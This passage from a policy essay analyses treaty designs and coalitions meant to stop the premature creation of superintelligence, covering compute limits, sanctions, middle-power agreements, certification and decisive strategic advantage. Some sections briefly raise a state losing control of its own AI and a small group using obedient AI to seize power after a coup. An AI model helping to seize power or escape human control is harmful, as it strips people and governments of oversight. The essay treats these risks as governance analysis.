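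They also discuss automatic penalties, for which the snapback of sanctions on Iran is a precedent, and AI systems that refuse to help with attacks on other countries. Nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable or how to prove to a rival that there is no other system that would help. Nearer-term steps include giving Congress more say over first strikes. They doubt that any single measure would be enough, and they admit that the strongest are far beyond what the United States would accept today.

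The task is easier if rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose a rival thinks being dominated would be ten times as bad as fighting a war to prevent it, so it prefers war if the chance of domination is above 10%. It sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against others. Multiplied together, these give a 15% chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If American promises and deposits lower the last figure to 30%, the chance of domination falls to 9% and the rival holds back. The promises don't have to be fully believable, and they may only have to last until others catch up.

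A restraint coalition could back its offers of shared benefits with deposits. In 2015, for example, the United States could have placed a large sum with a neutral party, to be paid to Iran if sanctions returned without a violation. Leaving the deal would then have cost the United States more, and Iran would have had some compensation. Chips are harder to use as a deposit because an outsider that seized a coalition's computing cluster could use it for the project it had agreed to give up. The host would therefore have to be a third country, or the chips would need locks that let the host disable them but not run them.

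Having several powers back the promise may also help, but only if none of them can block delivery alone. After the United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018, the European governments, Russia and China stayed in and wanted trade to continue. Most large European companies left Iran anyway, because they feared losing access to the American market and to dollars.

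## Treaty designs for advanced AI and the coalition each requires

Several groups of researchers have designed agreements that would apply these tools to advanced AI, and three of the designs differ mainly in who has to start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, starts with the United States and China. A plan that the AI safety groups Conjecture and ControlAI published around the same time starts with middle powers, which have some influence but can't match either superpower. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body, which a few willing states could set up, to certify how well each country regulates AI.

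| | US–China draft | Middle-power agreement | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | States with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | A small group can start |
| Main leverage | Chips and chipmaking machines | Trade | Access to members' markets |
| What triggers penalties | Large training runs, hidden chips, banned research | Crossing agreed red lines in AI research | Falling short of safety standards |
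| How penalties rise | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or airstrikes | Export controls, sanctions, embargo, full isolation; force in extreme cases | Loss of trade in AI goods and the inputs for making them |
| What joiners receive | Supervised use of AI chips, technical help | Open trade with members | Open trade, help with monitoring, safe AI technology |
| What happens to a member that leaves | It gives up its large chip clusters and may still face force | It faces the barriers that other outsiders face | It loses its certificate and its market access |

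Readers can check whether the parts of a treaty design fit together, but they can't learn from it whether a government would keep a promise to shut down its best companies or bomb a data center. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet and that many of their numbers are guesses. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text, they add that they are not policymakers or experts in international law. They list a precedent for almost every article, but a talk on the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, says only that governments have done similar things before, which doesn't mean it would be easy.

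### The draft led by the United States and China

The MIRI draft limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. Smaller runs need no permission. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, including DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

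Members also have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a facility that the coalition monitors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. In efficient use, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Sixteen would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, which is too slow to be much use to anyone trying to cheat.

MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. But 100 chips would reach the draft's ceiling on training compute in about four months. A thousand would reach it in 12 days and could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 model (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) in seven weeks. The chip limits therefore don't cover every cluster size that matters, so the draft also relies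 on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and a ban on research into more efficient training. Without that ban, dangerous projects would need less and less computing.

Outsiders can't normally buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members, and they need permission to buy other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include many in ordinary electronics. Members can trade AI chips fairly freely with one another, but Washington and Beijing must both approve any sale of chipmaking machines, in case the buyer builds up an industry and then withdraws. Outsiders could still rent chips inside the coalition, under supervision. This raises *s* in the participation condition, the chance of getting the benefit without joining. The drafters note that members could block this too.

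A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can then order an inspection at 24 hours' notice, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions. If any state is working toward superintelligence, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail or there is no time for them, members may sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its data centers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still includes these operations as a last resort.

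Any member may use force without waiting for a vote. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate. This avoids the deadlocks of the Security Council, but no member has a duty to act, so each can leave it to others. The United States and China would probably have to do the fighting.

The draft is weakest at restraining its own founders. The council can order an inspection only by consensus, so either founder could block an inspection of its own sites. Each founder would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the coalition's technical staff learned. The United States might therefore discover that China was cheating and still be unable to get the council to act. The United States could then attack a nuclear power by itself, leave the agreement or tolerate the cheating. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has the same difficulty when a member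 wants to sell to a friendly country.

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and meanwhile hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. After leaving, it can still face force if it tries to build superintelligence. A small state might comply, but a superpower leaving in order to race would have little reason to. The drafters point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They suggest that members could make leaving harder by installing switches in each other's clusters that permanently disable the chips, or by keeping important computers in third countries. These ideas resemble the deposits that Patell and Guest favor.

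The agreement also depends on Taiwan's chip factories, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. The draft proposes something similar for chips. That might settle the legal question, but the two founders would still depend on factories in the place they are most likely to fight over.

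### How outsiders could undermine it

The MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. MIRI has listed the ways that states that stay out of a treaty could cause trouble, and countermeasures for most of them.

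| What could go wrong | Main response |
|---|---|
| An outsider builds superintelligence | Deny it chips, then escalate to force |
| Watching outsiders costs too much for small members | The largest members pay for most of it early on |
| Members secretly move forbidden research abroad | Apply the research ban to their citizens and firms everywhere |
| AI researchers emigrate to outsiders | Pay for safer jobs at home, discourage travel, threaten arrest |
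| Members fear that an outsider will win, and start racing too | Share intelligence and be ready to disrupt the project |
| An outsider trains a model more capable than any the members have, so that merely running it is riskier | Monitor the model and, in extreme cases, destroy it |
| Outsiders design better chips and training methods | Deny them chipmaking machines and tighten the limits as needed |
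| Outsiders' firms undercut members' firms, and both lobby against joining | Ban imports of AI services from outsiders |

Emigration may be the hardest of these to prevent. The draft puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 people and notes a common belief that only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. A. Q. Khan's career shows how much one well-placed engineer can take to another country. Paying people to stay has a precedent in an international center that funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. But AI researchers earn far more than those scientists did, and an outsider that expected to win a race for superintelligence could offer them almost anything.

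The list also shows that the problem becomes much easier once both superpowers are members, because most countries with many AI chips depend on trade with one or both of them. Together, the two could probably bring in nearly everyone else. The draft is of little help if either superpower refuses to join.

### Starting without either superpower

The middle-power agreement is designed for that case. The proposal argues that middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence and can't stop one individually. If they side with a superpower, they have to hope that it keeps control of its AI and then respects their independence. The agreement is meant to pressure the superpowers into a system of inspections and limits like MIRI's.

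Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They also agree in advance on red lines in AI research and the penalty for crossing each one. The penalties begin with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. At the top of the scale, members treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and may respond in self-defense. Members impose each penalty together, so the target knows what to expect and no member has to go first.

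Nothing takes effect until the members have at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. As in Barrett's minimum participation clauses, a government can sign early without having to confront a superpower almost alone. The Carnegie Endowment notes that nobody agrees on which countries are middle powers, so a test of the threshold has to guess who would sign. Rough 2025 figures, with GDP at market exchange rates, give these totals:

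| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| EU and India | 21% | 23% |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada | 29% | 9% |
| The same group plus India | 32% | 27% |
| The same group plus Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 32% | 21% |
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 7% | 3% |

The EU and India could therefore activate the agreement by themselves. The GDP requirement is easier to meet, since the EU's economy is larger than China's at current prices, according to Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance*. The population requirement is harder, because a group of 14 larger OECD countries has only 844 million people (CEPS 2023), about half of what the agreement needs. India or several big developing countries would have to join, and India has a long record of refusing nuclear limits and getting exemptions from them.

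The threshold is reachable, but it may be the wrong measure because it counts members' size rather than their leverage over AI. The four places in the last row have most of the chip chokepoints outside the United States, yet they fall far short of both targets. The EU and India meet both targets without Taiwan's factories or South Korea's memory chips. A coalition chosen for leverage would have quite different members.

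A coalition with 20% of the world economy would probably also fall short of the tipping point. The countries that sanctioned Russia after 2022 produced more than half of world output, and Russia still found other customers. The United States and China would each be a much harder target than Russia. Under the plan, trade barriers would draw in more states over time, until one superpower joins to isolate the other. By the plan's own account, even total isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, so the plan depends on starting early.

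### Could a superpower pick members off?

One objection is that the United States could threaten or reward coalition members one at a time instead of confronting them all together.

Suppose the coalition has twelve members and needs nine to be effective. Membership is worth 4 to each, and the superpower can inflict losses of 20. If it spreads those losses over all twelve, each loses about 1.7 and everyone stays. If it threatens one member with the full 20, that member leaves. The superpower then doesn't have to carry out the threat, so it can use the same one on the next member. After four departures, the coalition has eight members, which is too few to be effective.

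Acting in unison is meant to spread retaliation across the agreement's members, but the superpower chooses whom to hit, so members would also have to compensate whoever suffers most. In the example, sharing a loss of 20 equally brings it back to 1.7 each, which they can all bear. The coalition against Iraq did something like this for Jordan and Turkey. The dispute over American chip legislation is a small test of whether Europe would do it for the Netherlands, and so far Europe has mostly offered statements.

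Coalition members cannot compensate each other for some losses. Japan, South Korea and much of Europe rely on American military protection, and no payment from India or Brazil could replace it. The threat of losing American support ended the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programs, and it could also make members abandon a coalition against American AI.

A superpower can also reward a member for leaving. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to help the United States beat China and to bargain over what they get in return. Chatham House describes a scenario in which states commit fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. A government that took such a deal while the coalition still threatened the superpower could probably get good terms.

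Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take to influence the superpowers, but thinks governments could not be persuaded to adopt it. It has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection", and it asks already overstretched governments to threaten an ally for the sake of the whole world. Leicht wants AI safety advocates to help middle powers protect themselves instead. That goal differs from the plan's, but the point about defection holds either way.

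Amadori, replying on the plan's behalf, accepts that the first version didn't deal with this problem and suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect. These would deter some departures, but they would also make governments more cautious about joining, and the remaining members would have to bear the expense of punishing a former partner just as their coalition was shrinking. Amadori argues more convincingly that a government that expects superintelligence to end in extinction or permanent American domination has nothing to gain from a favorable trade deal. That seems right, but it means the plan needs members whose leaders already hold this view firmly enough to risk their alliances for it, which GDP and population don't measure.

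### Certifying countries instead of banning a technology

Trager and colleagues' design requires much less. Their International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's regulators enforce them. It would certify countries and leave national regulators to deal with companies. This should reassure governments that worry about foreign inspectors learning trade secrets. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them specialized chips. Small countries could have the organization monitor their companies.

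GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares the regime it proposes to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that oversees aviation. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Neither organization has or needs military force to do its work.

The design addresses second-order free-riding by requiring that, after some lead time, a country could keep its certificate only if its own laws included the trade restrictions. In the ten-state example from the first section, each state lost 0.2 by cutting trade with a violator. If access to the certified markets is worth 3, a state that keeps trading with the violator avoids that loss but risks losing 3. Trager and colleagues point out that members would then need collective action to avoid enforcing the rules.

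This works as long as the organization is willing to withdraw certificates. If the United States failed to meet the standards, every certified country would have to stop buying American AI products, and many would press for an exception. Iverson's climate model has a similar weakness when one founder is "too big to punish". Customs officers would also struggle to decide which goods count as AI products, because more and more firms use AI somewhere in designing or making what they sell.

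Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of such a body within six months of a global summit. Researchers still discuss the idea, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites it. Many countries have since written their own AI rules, which a certifying body would need to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) catalogs such rules, which vary widely in scope. One, a 2025 Brazilian resolution, covers the use of AI in the country's courts.

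The EU has gone furthest in making access to its market depend on AI safety rules, but it acts alone and certifies no other country. Leicht observes that the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and expects American companies to ask their government for help whenever a rule becomes too burdensome. A group of certified countries might resist American pressure better than the EU can alone, provided its members didn't give in one at a time.

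The design's largest gap is AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. Trager and colleagues leave it out deliberately because they expect arms control to be slower and harder. National laws have the same gap. The EU's act exempts systems sold exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and similar exemptions recur across the twenty jurisdictions in the 2026 survey. Certification could make commercial AI safer in many countries, but a government could keep its certificate while building superintelligence as a weapon in a military laboratory.

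## Whether a lead in AI would let a small coalition police the world

All three treaty designs have trouble with a superpower that refuses to join or starts to cheat. Some people think that AI itself could solve this problem, because a coalition that got far enough ahead could stop any outsider, even a superpower. Their argument has five steps:

1. A few states lead in AI. Outsiders must be unable to build, buy or rent anything comparable.
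2. AI speeds up AI research. More research effort must keep producing progress, without running into a shortage of chips or ideas.
3. The lead widens. The leaders must discover things faster than outsiders can copy or steal them.
4. The lead becomes economic and military superiority. The leaders must have time to build factories and weapons, and an answer to their rivals' nuclear forces.
5. The leaders can detect and stop any outsider. They must be able to find hidden projects, be willing to act, and stay united.

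If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the conclusion has only about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). The second step has the best evidence so far, since AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. The later steps are much more doubtful.

### Decisive advantage and the coalition of democracies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". Such an advantage could produce a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A coalition would count as a singleton only if its members made decisions as a single agency.

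Policing a single technology is only slightly more modest than policing the world if a superpower has to be forced to comply. A coalition that could shut down China's data centers against China's will could probably force China to accept most of its other demands too.

The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. In the online discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Others replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany, and that a cautious government wouldn't gamble its existence on a 50% chance of supremacy. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused and in 1949 tested a bomb based on a stolen American design. In the same discussion,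 the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a very fast change in capability could give whoever achieved it a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, expand quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would do better to give up the competition than to face a stronger opponent. Amodei thought that even a temporary advantage might become a durable one.

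Amodei's 2026 version, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require members to share chips, defend one another, coordinate safety rules and reject AI-powered repression at home. Each member would remain sovereign, and ideally the whole world would join. The plan would change every term of the participation condition.

Amodei imagines 100 million genius-level AI systems, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacturing, 10 million on intelligence and so on. A country whose AI was three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000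 Iraqi ones.

But that victory left most of Iraq's nuclear program for inspectors to find. Superiority in battle helps a coalition stop a project it has already found. Better AI would presumably also help it find projects, by sorting through satellite images and intercepted messages, but a small hidden cluster may leave very little evidence.

### Growing faster than everyone else

A leading country might not have to attack anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether it could simply grow until its rivals no longer mattered. Today, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If machines could do all mental and physical work, however, a country could use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

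Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so the larger economy always grows faster. With k at 0.0005, two blocs that start with outputs of 60 and 40 develop like this:

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share | Larger bloc's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
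| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

Most of the gap between the blocs opens in the last few years, when the larger bloc is growing faster than any economy ever has. The formula gives infinite output soon afterwards, so some physical limit would have to slow growth before then.

Forethought thinks the leader would need more than half of world output at the start, because the countries it left behind could trade with one another. The United States has about a quarter, or more than half together with its allies. AI might also lift the United States above half by itself. Forethought estimates that a gain like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70%. Cutting off trade would be painful, since no country makes everything it needs, but a country growing this fast could recover quickly.

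Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. A follower can adopt what the leader had to discover, and it can buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also compete to sell their systems abroad. German manufacturers, for example, would use American AI to build robots in German factories, and those robots would stay in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block sales that make the country richer. If a coalition tried to block such sales, every member and every company would be tempted to keep selling while the others stopped.

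In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) used a RAND model in which a lead in AI can grow or shrink. It simulates a leading and a following bloc over 20 years and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. The gaps can widen because better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces lessons that improve the AI, and the extra income buys hardware, while copying narrows them. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most of the other assumptions at random from wide ranges.

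| Result, averaged over all head starts | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The blocs converge | 21% |
| The income gap widens, but stays below 100-fold after 20 years | 28% |
| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 51% |

These shares depend heavily on how Sytsma sets one number in the model, so they shouldn't be read as odds. The number determines whether a lead in AI quality reinforces itself or fades, and Sytsma draws it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. About five eighths of the runs therefore assume that a lead reinforces itself, and those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. By a rough calculation, the leader reached a 100-fold gap in about 78% of these runs and about 5% of the others. The model is more useful for showing how much depends on steps two and three than for showing that they are true.

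The upper end of the range depends on three guesses: that automating AI research speeds up software progress fourfold, that half of this progress matters to technology in general, and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and remains under control, and points out that a large economic lead is not the same as the power to coerce.

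Slower growth would give a coalition a much smaller lead. In another RAND model, embracing AI agents raises annual economic growth by 3.8 percentage points between 2025 and 2045. If only one of two equal blocs got that boost, its economy would be about twice as large as the other's after 20 years, which is far from enough to police the other bloc.

The speed of growth may matter more than the length of the lead. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares countries to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch one after another. The distance between them grows, even though the time between them stays the same. A country one year behind has about 2% less output than the leader if economies double every 30 years, and 50% less if they double every year.

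### Nuclear forces and the time needed to build

In its growth argument, Forethought deliberately leaves out whether other countries would fight. Several of the likely outsiders have nuclear weapons, so the fourth step depends heavily on whether AI could protect a coalition from those weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear AI could do this by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defense that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence had designed them.

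Even a nearly perfect attack could leave a serious risk of nuclear retaliation. Suppose a first strike destroys 95% of an outsider's warheads and missile defenses stop 90% of the rest. Each warhead then has a 0.5% chance of getting through. If the outsider has 100 warheads, there is a 39% chance that at least one lands. If it has 600, roughly the size of China's stockpile, the chance is 95%. Even if the strike and the defenses each work 99% of the time, the chance with 600 warheads is still about 6%. These figures assume that failures are independent, which they wouldn't be, since a sensor that can find one submarine can perhaps find them all. But the leader could never test the whole attack before it had to work.

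Nuclear weapons deter an invasion better than they deter quiet sabotage. A government might not risk its own destruction over one wrecked data center unless it believed the data center was its last chance to avoid permanent domination. A coalition would face that risk of nuclear retaliation each time it enforced its rules.

Superior AI would be easier to use against states without nuclear weapons. But the MIRI researchers think a coalition that controls the chip supply could keep most of those states from building dangerous AI without using superior AI. The coalition would need its lead mainly against great powers, where it is least reliable.

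Building things also takes time. Sytsma cites 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data center. AI might shorten these times, and Forethought guesses that after AGI the stock of machines and buildings could double in about a year. Even then, a country that began with a quarter of the world's stock would need almost five years to own ten times as much as everyone else combined, if no one else's stock grew. The size of any takeoff also depends on whether land, energy or materials run short, according to a technical note from the funder Coefficient Giving. In a comment posted with Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo judges that recent work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

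A coalition may not need overwhelming quantities of everything. Cyberweapons can be made without factories, and a few thousand good interceptors could matter more than a tenfold lead in steel. Five years is therefore too long an estimate for some kinds of advantage, though probably not for a reliable defense against nuclear missiles.

### Theft and the temptation to act early

Software is the easiest part of a lead to lose. A state that steals the leader's best model every six months stays at most about six months behind in software, however fast the leader advances. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts therefore expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

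A country that steals an AI model still needs chips to run it. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* quotes an estimate that Huawei will reach 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With so few chips, China could run a stolen model, but far fewer copies of it than the United States could. Chinese companies have still stayed close to the leaders, partly by using smuggled chips and data centers abroad. The coalition of democracies therefore depends on export controls that the United States and its allies have struggled to maintain. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor that governments could control.

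If AI research became fast enough, theft might be too slow to help rivals catch up. One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that spying and leaks happen at a human pace. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

That is a big condition, because rivals would have good reason to do both. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower tries to deny the leader chips and slow its research. When the lead in AI was self-reinforcing, a strong effort that began after the leader was five times richer prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12% of cases. Starting earlier roughly doubled that success rate. When the lead grew only through investment and wider use, the late effort succeeded in 93% of cases. A government that fears a self-reinforcing lead therefore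 has reason to act before it is sure one exists.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals in this situation to sabotage each other's projects.

A coalition would have trouble managing these fears. It could deter others only by showing its lead, but that would warn its rivals during the years when it was still building its defenses.

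### Advancing the technology it forbids

A coalition that enforces restraint through superior AI must keep developing the capability it forbids to everyone else, because outsiders will catch up if it stops.

Whether this defeats the purpose depends on what the coalition fears. It makes sense for more responsible states to keep the technology if the danger is that dictators or terrorists will use it. But if the danger is that nobody can control it, the enforcer's own projects are as dangerous as anyone's, and more so if they are further ahead. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state could win the race and then lose control to its own AI. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

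Amodei worries about both dangers. Members of the proposed coalition would test their most powerful models, and governments could block unsafe ones, so the members would accept some limits. But they would keep building stronger AI, because the plan depends on it. The plan is mainly for democracies to stay ahead, and only partly for restraint.

A lead could still give a coalition time for safety work. A coalition that is two years ahead, and needs a one-year lead to police outsiders, can pause for one year. To pause for longer, it would have to freeze its rivals' progress too. Its own lead would then no longer need to grow. In principle, it could use its superiority once, to impose a freeze on everyone including itself. But by then it would already have built very dangerous systems, and outsiders would have to trust it to give up its advantage when it was strongest.

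The nuclear powers also exempted themselves when the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five of them keep their bombs in return for a promise to negotiate toward disarmament. Other members have complained ever since that the five haven't kept that promise. That exemption at least covered a weapon whose effects everyone understood, while an exemption for AI would become more valuable, and possibly more dangerous, every year.

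It would also strain relations within the coalition. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from later doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the original 51. Forethought thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together.

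That seems optimistic for a bloc in which one member produces nearly half of the output and has most of the leading AI companies. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have influence because the United States needs their machines and chips. They could lose that influence by helping it build an overwhelming lead. Forethought advises middle powers allied with the United States to build data centers and factories at home, to keep their nuclear forces if they have them, and eventually to demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centers if the United States cut off their access to its best AI. Allies that need such a weapon against their leader don't have the unity that the fifth step requires.

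The leading country faces a similar danger at home. To keep its technology from spreading, it would have to override many of its own companies and give up a lot of trade. Forethought suggests that a small group might impose this discipline after a coup, using obedient AI to run the government. Amodei warns that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Tight central control would make enforcement more effective, but would also help a few people seize the coalition's power.

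### Who gets to make the rules

The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have about 55% of world output and 13% of the world's people. Amodei's coalition would start with countries like these and write rules that everyone else would eventually have to accept.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that an engineered virus or an out-of-control AI system could harm people anywhere, and that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, which may be outside the coalition. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor cyberdefenses. Ryan contrasts the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

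Ryan would give authority over the most dangerous systems to a body broader than any single coalition, with the United Nations involved. This would probably get inspectors into more countries. But broad bodies often can't act. The Security Council, for example, did nothing about Syria's hidden reactor. Ryan concedes that talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

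Other critics distrust the people making the argument. The American magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, and objects to strengthening the American military under the present US government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China serves the companies that tell it. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but it has also given up business for this policy by refusing to serve majority Chinese-owned companies, so self-interest is not the whole explanation.

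These objections matter for enforcement as well as fairness. A coalition that needs other countries to admit inspectors, report smugglers and refuse sales has to persuade them that its rules are reasonable. It could ignore their objections only if it were strong enough to do without their help, and other countries would have the most reason to fear a coalition that strong.

### Building AI that refuses to dominate others

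Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons respond to court orders and legislation, with judges or a legal panel perhaps holding an off switch, and that governments ban their domestic use. These measures would help protect the coalition members' own citizens but would do much less for outsiders, because a foreign attack can be legal under the attacker's own laws.

Under Forethought's proposal for middle powers, the United States would build superintelligence that helps it grow rich but refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In the optimistic case, the United States would give up little, since it could still defend itself and would gain its allies' cooperation.

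To be binding, however, the refusal would have to survive every attempt to get around it. The United States could try to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it, change the law or bomb the data centers where it runs. If none of these could work, the country would have permanently handed military and political power to a machine, which Forethought admits might seem insane to Americans. For outsiders, checking the arrangement would be like predicting who would win a civil war. Forethought expects a more gradual process at best. Allies could begin by asking to see the written rules for the American government's AI and pressing for military AI that obeys international law.

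Such a system would also hinder enforcement, because AI that never interfered with another country's sovereignty couldn't help shut down a forbidden project there. The designers would have to add an exception for dangerous projects, and outsiders would want to know who decides when it applies. If the coalition decides, the AI's refusal to interfere protects outsiders very little. If using the exception requires the agreement of states outside the coalition, those states could block action to protect a friend, as China has done for Pakistan in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

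## How the spread of AI changes the coalition required

A coalition has to restrain more actors as more become able to build or obtain the forbidden AI. Their number grows as AI gets cheaper to train, and it can jump suddenly when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

### Falling compute for a given capability

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also get cheaper, so each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before.

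Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They compared larger and smaller models that Meta had trained in the same way to find how much capability comes from compute alone, and credited the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their central estimate is a sixfold improvement a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

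MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead looks for the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute required fell by a median of 16 times a year, or nearly 60 times using a weighted average. Individual results in the full analysis range from 2 to 30,000 times because each is based on only a handful of models. MIRI expected a fall of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% chance of between 2 and 200 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates 10 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50.

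MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers repeat what somebody has already done. Followers know it's possible, and they can train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation). If a coalition stopped everyone before a dangerous model existed, outsiders would have no such model to distill, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide to how soon one of them could build the first.

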